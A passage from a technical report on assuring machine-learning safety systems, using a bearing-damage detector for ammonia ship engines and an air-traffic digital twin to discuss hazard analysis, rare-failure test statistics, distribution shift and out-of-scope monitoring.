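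System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with the losses that people want to prevent. The team draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. It then asks how each command could be unsafe and what could lead a controller to give it. Here the controller is the ship's engineer, the network supplies part of the feedback, and the command is to stop the engine for inspection. STPA considers four kinds of unsafe command:

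- The engineer does not stop a damaged engine, perhaps because the network gave no warning.
- The engineer stops the engine when the ship needs it, for example to steer through a narrow channel.
- The engineer acts too late or in the wrong order, such as by opening the engine before clearing ammonia from the fuel lines.
- The engineer ends the stop too soon and restarts the engine before the repair is complete.

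The second and third errors can follow a correct warning, so a more accurate network would not prevent them. The third also makes a false alarm more serious. On a diesel ship, a false alarm mostly wastes the engineer's time. Ammonia is toxic, so an unnecessary inspection could expose the engineer to fuel left in the lines, a hazard that no amount of vibration data would have revealed. The limit on false alarms, which the diesel version needed to keep engineers' trust, now also protects them from direct harm.

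The company might respond with a written instruction to clear the lines first. IMO says authorities should not normally allow claims of equivalent safety that replace a design measure with a procedure. A lock that keeps the engine closed until a sensor detects no ammonia would be easier to defend.

Neither method can show that its list of hazards is complete, because the group finds only the hazards that someone in it can imagine. Including people who have handled ammonia in refrigeration or fertiliser plants would help.

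The team should also plan for hazards it has missed. Markussen and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram with an unsafe condition in the centre. The causes of the condition and the barriers that prevent it are on the left, and the barriers that stop it from becoming an accident are on the right. The barriers on the right often depend on somebody detecting the condition. A model may give no alarm in a situation it was not trained for, so detection has to be independent of the model. The engine network currently has no independent backup to detect damage it misses between routine inspections.

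### Deciding how much risk to accept

IMO describes two ways to judge a new design. The applicant can show that the design is as safe as an existing one, or compare its risk with general criteria.

For the first, the team could require that missed damage cause no more harm on an ammonia ship than on a diesel ship. Let f be the yearly number of damage cases, m the share that the network misses and c the average harm from a missed case, so that the yearly harm is f × m × c. If the diesel limit of 5% is acceptable, the ammonia limit is

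m(ammonia) ≤ 5% × [f(diesel) × c(diesel)] / [f(ammonia) × c(ammonia)].

If damage were twice as frequent on ammonia engines and each missed case did 2.5 times as much harm, the limit would fall from 5% to 1%. The team does not know either ratio yet, but it now knows to investigate them and can use cautious estimates in the meantime. Any error in the original 5% limit would carry over to the new one.

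The second approach requires someone to set the criteria. Markussen and colleagues explain that Norwegian regulations require petroleum companies to have criteria for acceptable risk but let each company set the limits. Companies can therefore reach different conclusions about the same system. Shared technical standards reduce such differences for familiar equipment, but at the time of their paper the petroleum industry had no AI guidelines of its own.

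Existing safety standards limit what a company may claim. If a function controls a dangerous process and its developers did not follow a safety standard, the company must assume that a dangerous undetected fault will occur more than once every ten years. It may assume that a barrier depending on human action reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most. With one such barrier, the best it can claim is about one dangerous incident per system every 100 years, or one a year across 100 systems. These limits are not written for a system that only advises, like the engine network, but they show how little reliability a company may claim for ordinary software and the people watching it.

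### Bounding the domain and borrowing evidence

The team can reduce its task by narrowing the operating domain. It might limit the claim to one model of ammonia engine, one lubricating oil and a stated range of loads. It should also limit the combinations of conditions. If every test at low load had cool bearings and every test at high load had hot ones, a hot bearing at low load would be within both tested ranges but unlike any of the tests. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which concerns a computer model of UK air traffic, suggests grouping similar records and drawing a boundary around each group. Software can then warn users when a new case falls outside all the boundaries.

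Within those bounds, the team may be able to use evidence from the diesel engines. To do so, it must identify the engine features that the diesel results depend on, show that the ammonia engine shares them, and explain why the remaining differences do not matter.

If the ammonia engine can also run on diesel, the team could test the argument by running the engine on each fuel at the same load and speed and comparing the vibrations. The bearings and sensors are the same in both runs, so a large difference would probably come from the fuel. Similar vibrations would support borrowing the diesel results for healthy engines. They would not show that damaged bearings vibrate similarly on both fuels, unless the team also ran damaged bearings on a test bench.

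### What a dataset leaves unspecified

The designers want the network to warn whenever a bearing is damaged, early enough for the engineer to act. The labels record only which engine-days had damage. A network could match them by responding to the bearing or, as in the ammonia proposal, to something that merely accompanied the failures. The labels don't rule out the second. The difference between what designers intend and what their examples specify is often called the specification gap.

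Labels can also differ from what people meant. In the air-traffic data that Keane and colleagues use, the instruction "descend when ready" is commonly misrecorded as "descend now", because that is the recording system's default. A simulated aircraft would then descend at once where a real pilot would wait. Checking every radio transmission would take too long, so the team uses radar data to measure the pilot's delay and correct the labels. This works because radar provides a second record of what happened.

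Experience in an established domain can narrow the gap, since somebody is likely to notice a label or output that makes no sense. In a new domain, the team has to write down what it wants in cases the data do not cover. For the engine network, these might include damage at low load, damage just after a change of fuel, and a healthy engine with a loose sensor. If no example shows the intended output, the team needs a new test, a written rule outside the network, or a narrower claim.

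### Adding causal and physical knowledge

*AI + Safety*, a DNV position paper (Agrell, Hafver and Pedersen, 2018), argues that high-risk systems need a combination of data-driven and causal models. Engineers design such systems to fail rarely, so a model that learns only from observations has few serious failures to learn from.

They explain the problem using golf and a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Data from past tournaments is enough to predict how far a professional will drive the ball. Predicting the distance if every player had to use a 5-iron requires data on shots with that club. But no amount of data from Earth is enough to predict a drive on the moon without knowing what determines how a ball flies.

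Physics makes the last question fairly easy. Without air, there is no drag or lift, so a ball that leaves flat ground at speed v and angle θ travels v² × sin(2θ) / g, where g is the strength of gravity. At 70 metres per second and 10 degrees, with lunar gravity of 1.62 metres per second squared, it would travel about 1,030 metres. The answer is reliable because people know the law of motion and the conditions on the moon. If they had wrongly assumed that the moon had air, they would have trusted a wrong answer from their formula.

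Agrell and colleagues draw five recommendations from the argument:

- Use data to learn how conditions vary in practice.
- Use physical and causal knowledge to predict beyond the data.
- Train fast data-driven models on the results of slow simulations, so that operators can use them in real time.
- Penalise a model more heavily in training for errors with serious consequences.
- Assess uncertainty rigorously.

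The third recommendation can supply examples of failures that have never happened, but a model trained on simulated failures also learns any mistakes in the simulation.

For the engine, a heat balance could provide knowledge that does not depend on the fuel. If oil carries away the heat from friction in a bearing, then

P = q × s × ΔT,

where P is the friction power, q the oil flow, s the heat needed to warm a kilogram of oil by one degree, and ΔT the oil's rise in temperature. Suppose the flow is 0.5 kilograms per second and s is 2,000 joules. Five kilowatts of friction then warm the oil by 5 degrees, and ten kilowatts by 10. A rule based on this relation could warn of rising friction without any examples of ammonia failures. It would also give the independent check that the network lacks, provided it used its own temperature sensors. But the team would have to confirm that ammonia does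 not alter the oil and that little heat reaches it from elsewhere. The equation also cannot tell the team how often bearings will fail, or whether every kind of damage increases friction early enough.

By 2024, DNV's advice to the petroleum industry put more emphasis on safeguards outside the model. Markussen and colleagues still report plenty of data on normal operation and little on faults, and they include models that combine data with physics among the relevant types of AI. But they assume that the model will sometimes be wrong, so their main safeguards are independent controls, automatic shutdowns and keeping people away from danger. This is partly because Havtil's regulations already require independent barriers. Models that use physics are compatible with this approach, because a physical model can be one of the barriers.

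### The airspace digital twin

The air-traffic model that Keane and colleagues describe combines physics with learning in much the way that Agrell and colleagues recommended. It is a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system that can predict how the system will behave. Project Bluebird, which includes the air traffic company NATS and the Alan Turing Institute, built it to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft. The top claim of its assurance case is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Context statements define the airspace, the training course for human controllers, the twin, fidelity, accuracy and the intended uses. The argument then has four parts, with eleven main claims:

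| Part | Main claims |
|---|---|
| Data | The data are relevant and realistic; they are of good quality and intact |
| Virtual environment | It represents real data accurately; it replays recorded flights accurately; it generates suitable artificial scenarios |
| Flight predictor | It matches the training college's simulator; its average predictions match real flights; it expresses uncertainty correctly |
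| AI agents | The connection to them preserves accuracy; people can assess their performance; they can explain their plans |

The team compares the data with the real world, the replay with the data, and the predictions with the replay. These comparisons help the team find where an error began, but each part of the argument depends on the one before it.

To predict a climb or descent, the twin uses a standard equation that balances an aircraft's energy. The equation needs quantities such as drag, which vary between flights in ways that controllers cannot see. For descents, the predictor therefore learns drag at altitude h as

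D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …,

where μ is the average drag, the φ terms are typical ways in which drag departs from it, and the α terms are weights drawn at random for each simulated flight. The physical equation helps to keep the simulated flights realistic, and the random weights make them vary as real ones do.

Keane and colleagues compare simulated descents of Boeing 737-800s with real ones that they kept out of training. The share of simulated flights that reach the bottom of the descent within a given time differs from the share of real flights by at most about 16 percentage points. The simulated times would have to move by an average of 31.8 seconds to match the distribution of real ones. Nobody has decided whether these results are good enough. The team can require average predictions to beat the industry's standard model, but that model gives only one prediction per flight,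 so it can't be used as a benchmark for the spread. For now, the team looks at whether the distributions appear similar and whether its own results improve.

The case also contains test results for GPT-5, a language model used to generate artificial traffic scenarios. The team requires a perfect score on basic tests, such as producing the requested number of aircraft, and GPT-5 achieved it after feedback on its errors. This shows that it can follow instructions on a simplified grid, but not that its scenarios resemble real traffic. Keane and colleagues describe possible tests of this resemblance but give no results.

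Air traffic control is an established domain, so other parts of the assurance case can draw on its fixed minimum distances between aircraft, a course with 12 versions of its assessment, and experienced controllers who can judge an agent's plans. But it has no accepted limit for errors in a simulated distribution, because nobody needed one before.

Keane and colleagues use the case to show what evidence they still need, and do not claim that the twin is assured. They leave safety out because the twin is currently for training and development. They also don't know whether they can assure the twin separately from the agents that use it, since the combination may behave in ways that neither part does alone. Live data would need continual checking, and they note that current certification processes do not allow for learning in real time.

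### Releasing in stages

Project Bluebird also plans a live shadow trial, in which the software follows current traffic. The ammonia trial proposed earlier would work similarly and could be the first of three stages.

| Stage | Use of the network | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company records the outputs, and crews inspect engines as usual | Too many warnings on healthy engines; an inspection finds damage that the network missed; readings fall outside the agreed bounds |
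| 2 | Engineers see the warnings but keep their usual inspections | Engineers begin to skip inspections; an inspection exposes someone to ammonia; any reason from stage 1 |
| 3 | The company reduces routine inspections | The network or its backup misses damage; the engine, fuel or oil changes; any earlier reason |

The company should agree the limits with the shipowner before each stage and name someone outside the sales team who can stop the trial. If it waits until the results arrive, it may be tempted to dismiss a missed failure as a special case. DNV GL describes similar decision gates, where a project has to show enough evidence to continue. IMO lets an authority give a design preliminary approval, subject to a list of conditions the applicant has to address in the final version.

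The move to stage 3 needs the strongest evidence, because crews would give up inspections that might have caught the network's mistakes. Markussen and colleagues warn of this risk when companies use AI to justify less frequent maintenance. If healthy ammonia engines set off constant warnings in the first stage, the project could end within weeks. Several months without warnings would be harder to interpret, because there may have been no damage to detect.

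## What a test set can show when failures are rare

The engine network detected the damage on all 60 diesel engine-days that had any. But a network that misses 3% of damage cases would also detect all 60 about one time in six. The company therefore has to work out how high the true miss rate could be, given this result, and whether that is below the 5% limit in its safety requirement.

### From a perfect score to an upper limit

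Suppose that a network misses each damage case with probability p, and that the cases are independent, so that the result on one does not change the odds on another. It then detects a single case with probability 1 − p, and all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

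For more than about 30 cases, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Sixty independent cases with no miss give a limit of 4.9%, just inside the requirement, while twelve give 22%.

The 95% refers to the method. If a network's true miss rate is 5% or more, a team that accepts networks only when this limit is below 5% will accept it at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular network is good enough also depends on what the team knew before the test, so it need not be 95%.

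To allow one miss, the team adds the probability of exactly one miss, n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none. It then finds the smallest n for which the sum is at most 5%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Misses in the test | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 59 |
| 5% | 1 | 93 |
| 1% | 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |

The third row matters for ammonia engines, where the illustrative comparison of harm in the previous section lowered the limit to 1%.

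The smallest test is also risky for the company, because a good network that misses only 1% of cases would fail the 59-case test 45% of the time. The same network would pass the 93-case test, which allows one miss, 76% of the time. The team has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it plans 59 cases but extends the test to 93 after a miss, a network with a true miss rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing.

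### Cases that depend on one another

The 60 days are not independent, because they came from only 12 failures, an average of five days each. Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if days from the same failure are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. With m days per failure, n days are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. The 60 days are worth 60 cases if ρ is 0, 20 if it is 0.5 and 12 if it is 1, and the upper limits are 4.9%, 14% and 22%.

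The team cannot estimate ρ from the misses, because there were none, but it can look at the numerical score that such a network usually computes before issuing a warning. If days from the same failure have similar scores, the team should count 12 cases. It should also look for larger groups, since failures on sister ships might come from the same faulty batch of bearings.

Dependence between the training and test data is worse, because it raises the score itself. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for detecting pneumonia, developed with 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its developers first split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both sets and the network could use features of the patient instead of signs of disease. Its performance fell when they split the data by patient. The engine company should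 likewise keep all days of data from one engine in the same set.

To find such leaks, Schweighofer and colleagues suggest looking for inputs that correlate suspiciously well with the answer, and training a model on each input alone. For example, if the type of data recorder predicts damage almost perfectly, the network may have learned which recorder the company fitted to failing engines.

### Unequal classes and small subgroups

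A program that always answers "no damage" would be right on 2,940 of the 3,000 engine-days, an accuracy of 98%. It would miss every failure and still pass a correctly performed statistical test of the claim that its accuracy exceeds 97%. A reviewer can detect this by asking for four counts: days with damage, with and without a warning, and healthy days, with and without a warning.

The proportions in the test set can also mislead. Twelve failures in 3,000 engine-days is one for every 250 days of running, more than a shipowner would be likely to tolerate, so the company probably chose periods around known failures. This need not distort the miss rate, but it makes the warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose the network raises a false alarm on 3% of healthy days. The test set would then produce 88 false alarms and 60 correct warnings, so 41% of warnings would be correct. If real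 engines have damage on only 2 days in 1,000, only about 6% of warnings would be correct. The fleet's maintenance records would show which figure is more realistic.

An average can also hide a group on which the model fails. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample holds equal numbers of each colour, a system with 80% accuracy must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

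Reporting each group separately exposes the problem if each group gets its own upper limit. If two of the 12 bearing failures came from one type of engine, detecting both gives an upper limit of 78% on the miss rate for that type. To claim a miss rate below 5% for each of three engine types, the company would need 59 independent failures from each type, or 177 in all.

### Rare severe cases

Counting misses treats them all alike, but harm often has a heavy tail, where a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Suppose a missed failure usually costs $50,000, but one in a hundred disables the ship in a storm and costs $20 million. The average is about $250,000. A team that studied 12 missed failures would have an 89% chance of seeing no severe one, and if it saw none, it would estimate the average at $50,000. It is a warning sign if the average jumps whenever a new case arrives, or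 drops sharply when the team leaves out the largest loss. If the records contain no severe case, neither check will help, and the team has to estimate the worst outcome from engineering knowledge.

Failures can also have many rare causes. The Good–Turing estimate uses the causes that appear only once in the records to estimate the chance that the next failure has an entirely new cause. If 5 of the 12 failures had a cause that no other failure shared, that chance is roughly 5/12, or 42%. A perfect score on the known causes would then be weak evidence about almost half of future failures.

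### Wrong labels and repeated tests

The earlier check on the diesel engines found that nobody had opened the ones labelled healthy. If the network missed damage on just four of the 2,940 days labelled healthy, its observed miss rate would be 4/64, or 6.3%, and it would fail its requirement. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those four days, the team would have to check more than half of the 2,940 at random. However, one inspection can settle the labels for many days on the same engine, and the team could start with engines that developed a fault soon after being labelled healthy.

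The claim also weakens each time developers use the same test set. If 20 inadequate versions of a network each have a 5% chance of passing a separate test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend corrections for this. The simplest divides the permitted 5% by the number of attempts, so with ten attempts, each version would need 104 cases without a miss instead of 59.

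They also want to control the combined error when a model must meet several requirements on the same data. Dividing the 5% among the tests is stricter than necessary if the model has to pass all of them, because a model that falls short of one requirement would still have to pass the test for that requirement to be accepted.

Corrections of this kind don't help if developers study the errors and adjust the network to fit the test set. A reviewer should ask for a dated log of every evaluation, including the unsuccessful ones, and compare the test score with a score on fresh data.

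### The limit for very low failure rates

Some functions have to fail far less often than 1% of the time. If a system may fail dangerously no more than once in a billion hours, then by the same arithmetic a team would need about three billion hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show this. That would take about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night, and the count would start again whenever someone changed the software.

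A test with no misses also supports only modest predictions. Suppose that, before the test, the team considered every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the model then detects all n failures in the test, the probability that it will also detect all of the next m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The engine network detected all 12 failures in its test, so its chance of detecting all of the next 12 is 13/25, or 52%.

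Adding a second warning system does not remove the limit. The two systems will tend to miss the same failures, because faint early damage is difficult for both to detect. Systems that each miss 1% of failures would together miss only one in 10,000 if their misses were unrelated. To show by testing alone that together they miss fewer than one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 independent failures.

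### Prior evidence, targeted samples and simulation

A team can reduce the number of test cases it needs by using what it already knows. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the team to specify only part of the prior and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

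For example, the team might be able to justify a prior confidence θ that the miss rate is at most 1%. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 1% if this belief is right and only just above 5% if it is wrong. After n detections without a miss, the confidence that the rate is at most 5% is

θ × 0.99ⁿ / [θ × 0.99ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.95ⁿ].

With a prior confidence of 90%, the 12 failures raise confidence to 94%, and 19 would be enough for 95%. With a prior confidence of 50%, the 12 failures raise it only to 62%, and the team would need 72 to reach 95%, more than the 59 needed by the ordinary method. So the method saves testing only if the team already has strong evidence from outside the test, such as the service record of a very similar network. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that such prior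 knowledge is hard to gather for machine learning.

A team can also test suspected weak spots more heavily and then correct for the imbalance. Suppose it tests 100 independent failures at low load and 100 at other loads, and the network misses 8 in the first group and 1 in the second. The raw miss rate is 4.5%. As with the day and night images earlier, the team can weight each group's miss rate by its share of failures in real use. If only 10% of real failures happen at low load, the estimate falls to 1.7%. The team has to know these shares, and the method helps little if the network's real weakness is somewhere the team tested lightly. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) accepts such sampling if a precise mathematical argument supports it in the particular application.

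A team can simulate thousands of failures, but testing on them measures the network's miss rate only in the simulator. Even if the network misses almost nothing there, its real miss rate could be as high as d, the share of real failures that behave in ways the simulator does not reproduce, because in the worst case it misses all of those. To show by sampling that d is below 0.1%, the team would have to compare about 3,000 real failures with the simulator, which is as many as it hoped to avoid collecting. It can manage with fewer only if physics gives it other reasons to trust the simulator. Dong and colleagues ask that the simulator's fidelity be justified, that the simulations cover a wide range of scenarios, and that at least some tests take place in the real world.

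### Weighting robustness by frequency of use

Dong and colleagues propose a method that gets more information from each recorded case. A classifier is robust around an input if small changes to that input do not change its answer. Their method estimates how often the classifier is wrong in each small region of possible inputs, and weights the result by how often inputs from that region occur in use. If region i occurs with probability Opᵢ and the classifier is wrong on a share λᵢ of it, the overall failure rate is

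λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

They demonstrate the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. First they measure the smallest distance between recorded points of different classes, 0.004013, and divide the square into 62,500 cells of side 0.004. Next they estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the recorded points into a continuous distribution. They then test random points in each cell, count the errors, and combine the results using the formula.

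Counting errors requires a correct label for each cell. If a cell contains recorded points, their label applies to the whole cell. If their labels conflict, the whole cell counts as wrong. In an empty cell, the classifier's own majority answer becomes the label, so a classifier that is consistently wrong there would appear almost perfect.

This may partly explain why the estimates were lower than the ordinary test errors. For the three artificial data sets, the estimates were 0.49%, 0.83% and 0.52%, and the test errors were 1.8%, 8.0% and 0.79%. Both figures estimate the same failure rate if the test points occur as often as they would in use, but in the second set they differ almost tenfold. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to how robust the classifiers are.

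The upper limits also need checking. For the first data set, Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899%. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give an upper limit of about 0.88%. Either the variance column contains standard deviations or the reported limits are too low.

Images have far too many possible cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate frequencies from those, and check only a sample of regions. For a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and gas canisters, they reduce each 256-by-256-pixel colour image to eight numbers. They also tested a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training its model to resist small disturbances cut the model's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a loss of accuracy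 can outweigh the gain in robustness.

The method depends on seven assumptions, several of which are doubtful for the engine network.

| Assumption | Does it hold for the engine network? |
|---|---|
| Inputs of different classes are at least some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | Doubtful, because damage grows gradually and the last healthy day may look like the first damaged one |
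| The data occur in the same proportions as in use | Probably not, if the company chose periods around failures |
| All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label | Only where the first assumption holds |
| The model does better than random guessing in every cell | Unknown in cells without data |
| Inputs are evenly spread within a cell | Plausible for small sensor errors |
| The estimates for the cells and their frequencies are independent | Doubtful, because they use the same few failures |
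| With complex inputs, most of the uncertainty comes from which cells the team samples | Doubtful with only 12 failures |

Dong and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties and doubt that any equally rigorous method makes weaker assumptions. They expect the method to suit self-driving cars better, because millions of miles of road data are available. For the engine network, the method could reveal that small disturbances make warnings disappear, but it could not increase the number of failures from 12 to 59.

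### TÜV Austria's random samples

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, takes a simpler approach and insists on good samples. Nessler and colleagues, one of whom works there, explain the principle in a position paper. They require a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a statistical test on independent random samples from the domain. They argue that testers need the definition to draw the samples and the requirements to interpret the results.

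Nobody can list the probability of every possible input, so the definition describes a procedure for drawing one. In the version that Schweighofer and colleagues describe, it has three parts:

1. how the data arise and in what conditions the system operates
2. the technical requirements for its inputs, such as camera settings
3. a sampling strategy that a third party could repeat.

For the engine network, the first part would name the types of diesel engine and the second the sensors and their positions. Under the third, the tester might pick a ship at random, then one of its bearing failures, then one day from that failure. This gives every ship with a failure the same weight. Picking from a list of all failures would give more weight to ships that fail often and could produce a different miss rate for the same network.

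People may read the same definition differently, so Schweighofer and colleagues rely on how an average informed user would understand it. They compare this user with the average consumer in product liability law.

They illustrate the test with a model that must exceed 90% accuracy. A score of 94 out of 100 is not enough, because a model with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. A score of 188 out of 200 is enough, because that chance falls to 3.2%. By the same calculation, 12 failures would be too few to show that the engine network meets the 5% requirement, even though it detected all of them.

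The lessons from TÜV Austria's audits are mostly about what happens before anyone calculates a probability. Schweighofer and colleagues list these among the typical mistakes:

- Developers train and test a system on data from German-speaking countries, but intend to sell it across Europe.
- They imitate difficult operating conditions with image filters and never test the real ones.
- They put images from one video in both the training and the test set.
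- They use too small a test set to support a confident conclusion.
- They ignore a pattern of errors in unusual cases because the overall score looks good enough.

TÜV Austria has widened its approach since its first audit catalogue, which was restricted to supervised learning and low-risk uses. That catalogue, presented in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), assumed that new data would match the test data and not change after deployment. Winter and colleagues warned that this assumption might fail in automated driving, where developers collect data in one region and sell the model in another. The 2025 scheme is still not accredited, so its certificate means that a system meets TÜV Austria's own catalogue.

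### Domains where nobody can draw the sample

Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw the sample after training has finished. They reject fixed test sets for certification because developers would eventually learn something about the contents. Drawing a new sample is practical for the scratch detector, since a factory can photograph another 500 parts in an afternoon. For bearing failures, the company has to wait until they happen. If a diesel engine damages a bearing once in ten years, collecting 59 failures takes 590 engine-years, or almost six years with 100 engines, and the company would have to wait again for each new version of the network.

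The later paper, by Schweighofer and colleagues, defines test data more broadly, as data that developers have withheld from training and cannot inspect, which could include old records. An independent body such as a classification society could collect failure records from many shipowners, keep them hidden from developers and test each new network on a random selection. If the diesel network were tested on 47 more independent failures and detected them all, its total would reach 59.

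Random sampling also fails when someone chooses inputs to cause an error. Nessler and colleagues point out that such inputs usually come from outside the distribution the testers sampled, so a low average failure rate is not evidence that a model can resist attack. Schweighofer and colleagues require a separate assessment of possible attacks and defences, with tests that search for failures.

For ammonia engines, the company could write all three parts of the definition today, naming the engine, the sensors and the way to pick a failure, but the tester would have no failures to pick from. Suppose 50 such engines were in service and each damaged a bearing once in ten years. The 59 failures needed for a 5% limit would take about 12 years to collect, and the 299 needed for a 1% limit would take about 60. Tests on deliberately damaged bearings could produce cases much sooner, but the people running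 them would choose the damage, so the company would have to show that bearings at sea fail in the same ways and in similar proportions.

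## When data in use differ from the test data, or the model is updated

Even if the engine company found 59 independent failures and its network detected them all, the result would apply only to that version of the network, on engines like those in the test. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the University of York, says training data should represent the system's operating environment. Data that represent it at first may stop doing so as ships change speed, suppliers change parts and sensors age. Distribution shift is the difference between the data in a test and the data in use. If the company releases a new version of the network, the old test results describe a model that is no longer in service.

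### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the measurements from one engine-day and y the state of the bearing, damaged or healthy. There are two ways to write the probability of a particular pair:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

P(y | x) is the chance of damage given the measurements, and P(x | y) describes the measurements that damaged or healthy bearings produce.

| What changes | What stays the same | Engine example | Visible without labels? |
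|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | P(y \| x) | Ships sail more slowly to save fuel, so low loads become more common | Yes, in the measurements |
| How often outcomes occur, P(y) | P(x \| y) | A poor batch of bearings doubles the frequency of damage | Partly, in the share of days with warnings |
| The relation between them, P(y \| x) | P(x) | The shipowner starts to count fine surface cracks as damage | No |

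A real change, such as a switch to ammonia, can combine all three.

Slower sailing raises the miss rate only if the network performs worse at low loads. In that case, the team can reweight the miss rates for each load, as described earlier.

If a poor batch of bearings doubles the rate of damage, the number of missed failures also doubles, even though the miss rate stays the same. The warnings would hardly reveal the change. Under the earlier illustrative figures (damage on 2 days in 1,000 and false alarms on 3% of healthy days), a network that catches all damage gives warnings on 3.19% of days. If damage doubles, that share rises to 3.39%. It would take about a year of data from a fleet of 100 engines to distinguish this rise from chance. An increase in false alarms from 3% to 3.2% of healthy days would produce the same rise.

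The new rule about surface cracks does not change the measurements, so the team can discover its effect only from labels, which here come from inspections and failed bearings. Ordinary software monitoring does not help either, because a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use look normal, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. Their review of 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and related methods found many designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic use.

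Some shifts in the data mostly cause false alarms. In *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026), a bearing-fault detector kept recall between 0.995 and 1.000 as operating conditions changed, but its precision fell at higher loads. This is encouraging for diesel ships that change speed, but the detector received healthy measurements from each operating condition before any faults appeared. A ship that changes its load when a bearing is already damaged would not provide that baseline.

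### Failures inside and outside the tested scope

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine test results with the risk that a system leaves the conditions it was tested for. Let o be the share of relevant cases that are out of scope. The total probability of failure is

(1 − o) × P(failure | in scope) + o × P(failure | out of scope).

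A test on representative data gives an upper limit, q, for failures in scope. Nobody can test representatively outside the scope, because the possible inputs there are endless, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails there. If a runtime monitor flags a share d of the out-of-scope cases, the limit becomes

q × (1 − o) + o × (1 − d).

This formula assumes that the test data are representative and correctly labelled, that o is not an underestimate and d not an overestimate, and that the system handles every flagged case safely.

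Their example is a system that recognises stop signs on German streets. It may fail in at most 0.2% of cases, where a failure means wrongly reporting, without any warning of doubt, that there is no stop sign. The table shows how each further consideration changes the failure rate that the test has to demonstrate. Each row includes the considerations above it.

| Consideration | Highest acceptable limit from the test |
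|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are out of scope | 0.15% |
| A runtime check catches 30% of failures in scope | 0.21% |
| A location check flags 49.5% of out-of-scope uses | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The 30% is a cautious lower limit, based on a check that caught 85 of about 200 failures. For the location check, the assumptions are that half of the out-of-scope uses happen outside Germany and that satellite positioning detects 99% of those. Wrong labels more than cancel the benefit of the location check, because each one might hide a failure.

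Their formula slightly overstates the benefit of the runtime check because it applies the 30% as if every use were in scope. The error in this example is less than one in a million.

For the engine network, let q be 4.9%, the favourable limit that treats all 60 damaged days as independent. Suppose that 10% of damage cases are out of scope, that a monitor flags 80% of those, and that the network misses all the unflagged ones. The limit is then

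0.049 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

The claim of at most 5% no longer holds, although the test results have not changed. The team would need 89 independent failures without a miss, instead of 59, to restore it by testing alone.

The 10% and the 80% are themselves estimates, and other plausible values give very different limits:

| Damage cases out of scope | Monitor flags 50% | Monitor flags 80% | Monitor flags 95% |
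|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 9.4% | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 4.9% |

The team could easily underestimate the first number by counting days instead of damage cases. If only 2% of engine-days are out of scope, but damage is five times as likely on those days, then about 9% of damage cases are out of scope.

A flag also helps only if the fallback works. Here the fallback might be a message telling the engineer that the network cannot assess this engine and that someone should inspect it. If engineers ignored one in ten of these messages, the limit would rise from 6.4% to 7.2%.

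Kläs and colleagues object more fundamentally to figures like the 80%. They consider it "questionable" to use a learned monitor's detection rate in this calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. They recommend such monitors as a last line of defence, and accept figures for simpler checks such as satellite positioning. By that standard, the engine company could take credit for a sensor that identifies the fuel, but not for a network that detects unusual vibrations. With no credit for any monitor, the limit would be 14.4%.

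### How well monitors detect out-of-scope inputs

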